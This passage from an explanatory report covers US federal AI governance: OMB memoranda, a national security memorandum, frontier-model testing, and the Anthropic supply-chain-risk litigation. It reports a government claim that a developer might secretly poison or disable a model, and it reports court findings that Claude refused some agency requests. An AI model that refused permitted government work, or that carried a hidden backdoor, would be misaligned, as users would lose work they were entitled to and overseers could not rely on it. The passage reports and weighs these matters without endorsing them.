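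Agencies should describe these terms as "material to eligibility and payment". An agency can then end the contract for default if the seller refuses to correct a violation. The wording could also help the government in a False Claims Act case. None of the three memoranda requires developers to hire the outside safety auditors described in the Joint Commitment.

### What a president cannot simply drop

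Part of this system would survive a change of president because Congress put it in law. The AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 require OMB to issue AI policy and agencies to respond to it, but they leave most of the policy's content to OMB. Both acts are printed as notes in the U.S. Code title *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*.

| Requirement | Source | What a president could do |
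|---|---|---|
| An OMB memorandum on agencies' use of AI, with updates every two years for ten years | 2020 Act | Change its content, but not abolish it |
| A public plan from each agency for following the memorandum, or a statement that it does not use AI | 2020 Act | Change the template, but not the duty |
| Agency inventories of AI uses, public where practicable | 2022 Act, until about early 2028 | Change the format and detail |
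| A way to make AI contracts address privacy, data ownership and security | 2022 Act, until December 23, 2027 | Choose different contract terms |
| The seven practices for high-impact AI | OMB's choice | Have OMB weaken or remove them |
| Chief AI officers and agency AI boards | OMB's choice | Have OMB abolish them |
| Contract terms on truthfulness and neutrality | Trump's 2025 order and M-26-04, which expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it | Revoke them |

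The seven practices are the most important part of M-25-21 for anyone a government system might harm, but they have the weakest protection. The 2020 Act directs OMB to "identify best practices" for addressing discrimination, and to recommend ways to remove barriers to AI while protecting civil liberties and security. A memorandum that only gave advice on those subjects might satisfy the Act, which does not require an agency to test a system before using it or to switch off one that fails.

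The statutes extend OMB's authority to independent regulators because Congress used a definition of "agency" that includes them. M-25-21 therefore covers the Federal Trade Commission, which Biden's Executive Order 14110 did not.

The Biden and Trump administrations have had fairly similar policies on government use of AI. Trump revoked Biden's order, but OMB's replacement for the Biden-era memorandum kept much of its structure, including chief AI officers, agency boards and expanded inventories, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The change still delayed the safeguards, because Biden's version had generally given agencies until December 1, 2024 to adopt its minimum practices, while Trump's gave them until April 2026 to document compliance with the new set.

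### Military and intelligence systems

Presidential directives matter more in national security, where Congress has required less. The 2022 Act does not apply to intelligence agencies, and its inventory requirement exempts the Defense Department. OMB excluded national security systems from all three memoranda, though it encourages agencies to follow M-26-04 for those systems where practicable.

Trump filled part of this gap on June 5, 2026, three days after he signed Executive Order 14409. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced models quickly, from several suppliers, and to make sure they are reliable and controllable. It set a September 3 deadline for the defence secretary to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for other officials to produce a policy on governing AI in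 national security systems, and for a classified annex.

Memorandum 11 binds the officials it addresses, as far as existing law and funding allow. It imposes no direct duty on companies and gives nobody a right to sue, but an AI developer could lose its government business because of it. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which personnel depend, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's approval. A developer might regard the ability to shut off a malfunctioning or misused model as a basic safety measure, but the memorandum requires the government to hold that control.

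Agency heads must also, "to the maximum extent permissible by law", end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The memorandum does not define "pattern of conduct". The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

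Those requirements would matter legally because a company that defies a presidential policy may not be breaking its contract unless the contract contains that policy. The government can usually end a contract for its own convenience if it pays for the work done and certain costs. To end one for default, it must show that the contractor failed to perform, and the contractor can appeal.

Memorandum 11's promises to the public are weaker. It requires agencies to respect civil liberties and avoid unlawful surveillance, which they already had to do. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, dismissed this as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). That is somewhat harsh, since the memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance, but it creates no outside check on them.

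Congress has addressed the use of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, but in weak terms. The defence authorisation act that Biden signed in December 2024 declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Courts generally read a statement of policy as guidance that creates no enforceable duty, and "should" is weaker than "shall". The provision also sets no penalty and does not cut off funding for a system that violates it. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed a firmer measure that would have banned spending federal money to launch nuclear weapons with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. Officials who spend federal money in ways Congress has forbidden can face discipline or, in wilful cases,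 prosecution.

Executive branch guidance that accompanied Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI set a stricter rule, which prohibited agencies from using AI to remove human control over actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Memorandum 11 rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", and its published text does not mention nuclear weapons. The annex or other military policies may contain an equivalent prohibition, but the rescission still shows how easily a president can remove even a very important safeguard that exists only in a directive.

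### How much gets done

The most systematic evidence on whether agencies follow AI directives comes from *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), by Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho. They identified 45 requirements in a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act, then searched for public evidence that officials had met each one. They could verify fewer than 40%. They also checked up to 220 agencies for compliance with transparency requirements. Nearly half had not published an inventory of their AI uses, including some that were demonstrably using machine learning.

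The 40% figure probably understates compliance, because an agency may have finished a task without publishing anything. It also counts a minor report the same as a major policy. But neither problem explains the missing inventories, because agencies were required to publish them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress and can ask them for internal records, found similar problems. Its December 2023 report covered 23 large agencies, 20 of which had listed a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 had provided complete information on every use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors in their inventories. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

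OMB missed even a deadline set by statute. The 2020 Act gave it 270 days, until September 2021, to issue its memorandum. OMB issued it in March 2024, two and a half years late, and only then did the deadline for agencies' compliance plans begin to run. Nobody forced OMB to act sooner, and an ordinary citizen would have struggled to show a court that the missing memorandum had caused them a specific injury.

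Officials did much better with some of Biden's tasks. GAO reported in September 2024 that they had completed all 13 AI management and hiring requirements it examined, which Executive Order 14110 had made due by the end of March 2024. Most of this work fell to a few central offices, such as OMB and the government's personnel agency, which could act without waiting for hundreds of others. By July 2024, according to Brookings, at least 57 agencies had also appointed chief AI officers. Appointing someone is much easier to finish and verify than making every risky system safe. Stanford HAI's January 2025 follow-up, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, examined these appointments along with agencies' compliance plans and budget requests. It described the record on the earlier directives as "weak and inconsistent implementation".

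Evidence on compliance with Trump's memoranda is patchier. OMB gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies under M-26-04. The Department of Energy's (2026) letter establishing a mandatory department-wide policy is dated May 8, eight weeks after the deadline, though the department may have taken other steps earlier. M-25-21's April deadline for high-impact AI matters more to the public, but it is unclear how many agencies met it.

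Agencies are using AI more, which adds to the work of carrying out presidential directives on it. GAO found that 11 selected agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Adoption also varies widely between agencies, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, so a government-wide average could hide an agency that uses AI heavily and checks it poorly.

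### The gaps in Executive Order 14409

An order to assess frontier models is harder to carry out than an order to publish a list. Five weeks after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several questions the order leaves unanswered.

One open question is which models the framework covers, since the threshold is classified. If officials set it too high, the framework could miss dangerous models, and if they set it too low, they might not have enough staff to examine all the models it covers.

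The order also provides no new money. Agencies must use their existing budgets to pay for the work, which includes a clearinghouse for software flaws and expanded cybersecurity help for states and local authorities. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse but did not specifically request funding for it for fiscal year 2027. It could move money from other work, within the limits that Congress sets, but that would leave less for the other work.

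Responsibility is also divided. According to the research service, the NSA leads the classified benchmarking process, and the Treasury leads the voluntary framework that depends on it. Several other agencies and White House officials are involved in one or both. The order does not specify which organisation should do some of the technical work or what resources it will have. This arrangement has some advantages, since the NSA understands cyberattacks and the Treasury has close links to the banks that attackers target, but it also lets each agency plausibly blame another if the framework fails.

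Secrecy makes all these problems harder to detect. A classified benchmark keeps attackers from learning what the government can measure and stops developers from training their models to score just below the threshold, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the benchmark works. The research service also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of models and their flaws would be an attractive target for hackers.

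The framework could also miss a dangerous model even if officials carry out the order perfectly, because a developer may decline to take part and 30 days may be too short to find every serious risk. Fixing either weakness would require changing the order's terms.

### Who does the testing centre answer to?

CAISSI, the government's main civilian AI testing body, is part of the Commerce Department, but the White House has been taking more control of it. In about April 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage it with him, according to an October report by the news site The Information, summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Information also reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to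 the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

On November 8 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The account, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), came from two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but they broadly agree.

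A president may lawfully take a close interest in what Commerce Department staff do, and the change could help CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people told the AP that moving closer to Trump might bring it more prominence and money. It also badly needs stable leadership. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now runs it on an acting basis.

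Critics worry that White House officials could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. No public evidence shows that they have, but CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August, before either news report appeared. An informal reporting line makes the answer harder to find. If Trump had moved the centre by a published order, Congress could see who was in charge and who could approve a report. Members can still question Kratsios and Cairncross, whom the Senate confirmed, but they would first have to find out what CAISSI's staff had concluded.

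### Planning a release, or a statute

A developer that shows the government a new model under Executive Order 14409 deals with the NSA, the Treasury and perhaps CAISI. None of them controls export licences, which another part of the Commerce Department handles.

Approval from one government office may offer a company little protection against action by another. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, though the government had reportedly tested and approved it. Courts very rarely hold the government to an official's informal assurance, even if a company lost money by relying on it.

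This uncertainty most burdens companies that try to cooperate. A careful developer would leave spare weeks in its schedule, get any assurances in writing and prepare a way to restrict foreign users at short notice. Google can manage this, but it is expensive for a small company with one product and impatient investors. A less careful developer might skip the framework because it is voluntary and has little funding.

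Selling to federal agencies is more predictable. The developer can read M-25-22 and M-26-04 before it bids and negotiate over unclear terms. Once the developer signs a contract, a new president cannot change the terms just by withdrawing an OMB memorandum, though the government can usually end the contract. Military customers are riskier because a developer that limits how they use its model cannot be sure when its conduct becomes a "pattern" under Memorandum 11.

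The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing of some models before release. To decide, members would want to know how many developers take part, which models officials have tested, and the results. Little of this is public. Some members can get classified briefings but cannot repeat what they learn in a public debate. Both supporters and opponents of a statute can therefore cite the lack of public evidence about whether the framework works.

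When Trump took office in January 2025, Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers and his OMB memorandum on agencies' use of AI were both in effect. No statute required the government to collect the developers' reports, and Trump ended that requirement on his first day. The 2020 Act did require an OMB memorandum, so OMB had to replace Biden's, and it kept much of the original. This difference is a strong argument for a statute if a legislator wants frontier testing to outlast one president. But the first memorandum under the Act came two and a half years late, so a statute that ordered tests without funding the testers could easily lead to another missed deadline.

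## What happens when courts review executive action against an AI company?

A company can ask a court to block an unlawful order, but it may defeat one order and lose to a very similar one, as Anthropic did in 2026. After the company refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made two supply-chain risk designations, which are government findings that exclude a supplier from certain federal contracts on security grounds. A judge in California struck down one in August as unconstitutional retaliation. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems, but the government cannot enforce the much wider ban that Trump and Hegseth first announced.

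### What a judge can order

Lawsuits often take years, and a company may lose its customers before it wins. To prevent this, it can seek a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops a party from acting until the court decides the case. The company has to show that:

1. it is likely to win
2. it will suffer irreparable harm without the injunction
3. the hardship it faces outweighs the hardship to the other side
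4. the injunction would serve the public interest.

A company can ask a court for a preliminary injunction, which would block the government's action while the case proceeds. The Supreme Court set out the four-part test for these injunctions in 2008, after environmental groups tried to restrict Navy sonar exercises that could injure whales. The Navy won, mainly because the justices accepted senior officers' judgement that the restrictions would harm training. When the government is the defendant, courts treat the last two parts of the test, the balance of harms and the public interest, as one question. A company that challenges the Pentagon can therefore have a good legal argument and still be denied an injunction.

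A stay suspends a decision while a court reviews it. The government may ask a higher court to stay an injunction, and a company may ask a court to stay an agency's order. The test for a stay is much like the one for an injunction. Vacatur cancels an agency's action, usually at the end of a case. An injunction does not cancel the action but forbids officials to enforce it, and a judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court.

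An injunction binds the parties, their officers and employees, and anyone who knowingly helps them break it. Judges very rarely issue one against the president, so in 1952 the steel companies sued the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, instead of President Truman.

In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court limited whom an injunction may protect. District judges had blocked Trump's birthright citizenship order nationwide, including for people who had not sued. Six justices held that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief but no more, although this sometimes benefits others too. The majority gave the example of an order to turn off loud music, which helps every neighbour even if only one sued. The Court did not decide whether the same limit applies when a judge vacates an agency's action,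 and it left class actions available.

*CASA* made little difference to Anthropic, because the government's orders concerned only Anthropic. The ruling would matter more if a president imposed an unlawful rule on the whole industry. If one developer won an injunction, its competitors might have to bring their own cases, join a class action or hope that a court vacated the rule.

Officials who lose in court under one law can turn to another. A March 2026 injunction protected Anthropic from the orders at issue in the California case, but it did not stop the Commerce Department from sending the company an export-control letter in June.

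### A contract with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

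In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. On this view, a software company should not be able to forbid the military from doing something that Congress allows.

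The dispute grew worse because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article from Bot Mutiny, a news site that covers AI disputes, cites press reports that linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 and named the contractor as Palantir. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei had told it that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

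On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause, or he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

### Two social media posts and two designations

Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

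In its first ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) gave examples of how far these orders reached. The orders would have barred the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer-service chatbot ran on Claude from being a defence contractor. Neither post cited a statute. Lawfare reported that the 2018 supply-chain act could support a government-wide ban only if the secretary of homeland security, the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary all issued exclusion orders, after an interagency process and 30 days' notice to the company. None of these steps appeared to have happened.

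Hegseth made the formal designations on March 3. Each rests on its own statute, and the differences in wording turned out to be important.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
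| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Warning to the company | None required by the statute, but Congress must receive an explanation | Notice and a chance to respond, which an agency may delay for an urgent security need |
| Less intrusive measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The agency head must find that none is reasonably available |
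| Where the company can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
| Result so far | Judge struck it down on August 27, 2026 | Appeals court upheld it on September 25, 2026 |

Because of the last rule on where to sue, Anthropic had to go to two courts. On March 9 it sued in San Francisco over the two posts and the section 3252 designation. The same day, it petitioned the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court, to review the designation under section 4713 (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

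### The preliminary rulings

The first rulings came within a month and reached opposite results. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against both posts and the section 3252 designation. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

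In Washington, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused Anthropic's request to stay the other designation on April 8, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they considered the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company less serious than having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of government actions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. The court still agreed to hear the case quickly.

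### The California judgment

The government had given up part of its case by the time Lin issued her final ruling on August 27. The government's main justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once it hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what users ask it. To change anything, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before deciding whether to install it. In its later filings, the government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. Lin found no basis for suspecting this and noted that any software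 supplier could do the same.

She ruled for Anthropic on three main grounds.

Lin read the statute's terms "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" as describing covert attacks, so the statute does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law requires. He stated that no less intrusive measure was available but discussed none, and he gave Congress no explanation either. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

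The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for criticising it. In his memorandum, Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth and Trump had attacked the company's rhetoric and politics. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions, so the government had to prove it would have done the same without that criticism. She found that it had not proved this, partly because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone in the government treating them as a security risk.

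The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government bars it from competing for contracts and labels it a danger. Lin found no emergency that could justify delaying these steps. If Michael had asked first, Anthropic could have corrected his mistake about how Claude works.

Lin also thought the official reasons were a pretext. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement on a contract. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. Officials who feared sabotage seem unlikely to do either, although a negotiator might reasonably keep talking in the hope of terms that removed the danger.

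Relying on *Youngstown*, Anthropic argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave Trump the authority to order every agency to stop using the company's products. Judge Lin rejected the claim because Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly lacked that power. A president may therefore be able to tell agencies not to buy a company's AI, as long as he is not punishing its speech or denying it due process.

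Lin vacated the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's directive. She also issued a permanent injunction, because vacating them would not have affected Trump's order or stopped agencies from retaliating in other ways. She refused the government's request for a seven-day stay.

### The appeals court and the developer's influence

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that using Claude posed the kind of risk the 2018 act covers.

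Their reasoning begins with how Anthropic makes Claude safe. The company trains the model to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and to follow a "constitution", a document of principles and values meant to shape its character. Katsas observed that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the foreign operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as intended when needed.

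Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic's inability to alter an installed model therefore did not settle the question, because the military will want the next model and Anthropic will decide what values it learns.

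The majority then applied the statute literally. The statute covers a risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or "manipulate" its function, and the judges found that training a model to refuse a task fits that description. They did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

This part of the opinion has the widest consequences for AI safety. Every developer shapes what its model will refuse, and some safety proposals would require this. On the majority's reading, a developer that taught its model not to help design a pathogen would be manipulating the model's function, even if a statute had ordered it to. Before the Pentagon could exclude that developer, the agency head would still have to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably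 available. But the definition no longer protects an honest supplier, and the majority did not apply the other conditions strictly, accepting that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each use of Claude by each contractor.

The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments more quickly. The company had received only a short notice at first, and Anthropic (2026) told the court that the full written determination did not arrive until March 19. Anthropic then responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider. The judges considered any earlier failure to hear Anthropic harmless because the company had eventually made its case and lost. They also rejected the due-process claim because the Pentagon had promptly notified Anthropic and given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. They held that the need to move quickly allowed both steps to come after the exclusion.

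On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints this part of the opinion at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept giving it work. Negotiations continued even after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when he refused the contract clause. The judges gave little weight to Hegseth's insults because his post also complained about that refusal.

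### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Henderson thought the statute did not authorise the designation, so she did not reach the constitutional questions. Courts often interpret a general word in a list by looking at the words around it. In the statute's list, "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and Henderson concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think Congress meant the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

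The Supreme Court used Henderson's method in *Fischer v. United States* (2024), when it narrowed an obstruction law by reading "otherwise obstructs" in light of the specific acts listed before it. But the text of section 4713 also supports the majority's reading. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the acts in the section, and the word would add nothing if all of them already implied malice. Congress also wrote "any person" in 2018, though it had used "adversary" in the earlier statute. The textual arguments are close enough that the consequences matter, and they favour Henderson. Under the majority's definition, an ordinary software update could count as a supply-chain risk if it removed a feature that the Pentagon wanted.

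Some outside commentators made similar objections. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words about the threats behind the law suggested a different meaning. CCIA, the technology industry's trade association, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates more uncertainty for contractors. Its members sell to the government, so they have a direct interest in a narrower rule.

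On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and conflicts with Lin's decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs in support.

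The request for the full court to hear the case was still undecided on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, noting that it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, however, and appeals courts refuse most such requests. If the court agrees, it would normally set aside the September judgment while it reconsiders the case, but the designation would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it.

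### How two courts reached opposite results

The rulings differ largely because the courts applied different statutes. Under a broader definition, the D.C. Circuit could uphold a finding that Anthropic might manipulate Claude without calling the company an adversary. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, but her reading of that section's narrower definition did not control the broader one.

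The two courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. A contract dispute with the Pentagon doesn't explain either one well, so she had more reason to suspect punishment. The D.C. Circuit considered only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain, as a customer might plausibly do if it couldn't accept a supplier's terms.

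The two courts also had different records before them. Lin based her ruling on a memorandum whose central technical claim the government had abandoned. The D.C. Circuit was also reviewing Hegseth's June decision, made after Anthropic had replied, and could consider the risk from future versions of Claude. The judges drew different conclusions even from the same incident, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit majority treated refusals of government requests as evidence that Anthropic's restrictions could interfere with official work.

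Judges traditionally defer to the executive on national security because officials have secret information and expertise that courts lack. They defer most readily to predictions, such as whether a supplier might fail in wartime. They owe much less deference on what a statute means, especially after *Loper Bright*, and none on what the Constitution means. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference but quoted a 2010 Supreme Court decision, which said that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". At an earlier hearing, she asked a government lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

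The D.C. Circuit does not defer in every security case. On August 18 it found that the Pentagon had followed a faulty procedure when it listed Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, as a "Chinese military company". The court refused to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. In Anthropic's case, it treated the late hearing as harmless because the company had since presented its arguments to Hegseth and failed to change his mind. The distinction is real, but it gives officials an incentive to act first and hold the hearing later, when the person who made the decision has a reason to defend it.

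The two rulings are much harder to reconcile on free speech, because the same First Amendment applies under every procurement law. The Pentagon probably had mixed motives, since it wanted the contract clause and also resented Anthropic for arguing about it in public. When motives are mixed, the result can depend on which side has to prove its case. Lin required the government to show that it would have acted the same way without the criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that the criticism caused the exclusion. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, could still reverse Lin's ruling, but only the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court could correct the D.C. Circuit's.

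### Did agencies comply?

Agencies complied with the president. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the General Services Administration suspended it from a shared platform. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". Agencies acted far faster than they usually do on AI directives, no doubt because switching off a product takes much less work than testing one. Lin found that eight agencies besides the Pentagon had unlawfully issued orders ending their use of Anthropic's products. She ruled for five others, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because the evidence did not show that they had made final decisions.

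The defendants appear to have largely obeyed the March injunction. The administration removed the supply-chain labels covered by the injunction and allowed employees and contractors to use Claude again, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. In August, Lin wrote that the defendants had been complying for more than five months.

The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* recounts that after the March injunction, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban stood regardless. On September 3, a week after Lin's final ruling, Michael declared that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Pentagon and for the defence industry, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026) reported. His statement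 was accurate, because Lin's ruling did not affect the section 4713 designation. But a contractor that heard only his statement could easily have misunderstood it and might have dropped Claude from non-military work, which the injunction was supposed to protect.

### What the government may still do

The Pentagon may continue to exclude Claude from its information systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. MeriTalk noted that under the California ruling, the Pentagon may also buy from a competitor, provided it does so lawfully. The company never disputed this. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing in Washington, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs.

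Lin's injunction bars the agencies it covers from enforcing Trump's order against Anthropic. It also bars the government from enforcing Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with the company. But the head of a civilian agency could make a new finding under section 4713, which is not limited to the Pentagon. Anthropic would call this retaliation and might ask Lin to enforce her injunction. The government would answer that Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit to review such findings. That court's September ruling would favour the agency.

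An official who wanted to avoid Lin's objections would cite the 2018 act, write down the technical reasons before announcing anything, explain why milder measures would fail, give the company a hearing and keep quiet about its politics. A court could still find retaliation, but the company would have much less evidence of it.

Neither designation gives the government power over a model's release. The supply-chain statutes let agencies refuse to buy or use a product, and Anthropic remained free to sell Claude to everyone else. The threat of exclusion works best on companies that sell to the government and its contractors. A developer with little federal business could ignore it, however dangerous its model was. The Pentagon used the threat to press for fewer restrictions on a model.

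## Can the White House override state AI laws without Congress?

No, a president cannot cancel state AI laws by order, but can ask courts to strike them down and can try to make them costly for states to keep. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has to come from the Constitution, a treaty, a statute, or a regulation that a statute authorises.

States have imposed duties on AI developers that Congress has not. In December 2025, after Congress had twice declined to preempt state AI laws, Trump signed an order that calls for using lawsuits, federal money and two regulatory commissions against those laws. A year later, the order had not led to any known court ruling against a state AI law, and agencies had missed several of its deadlines.

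### What Congress declined to do

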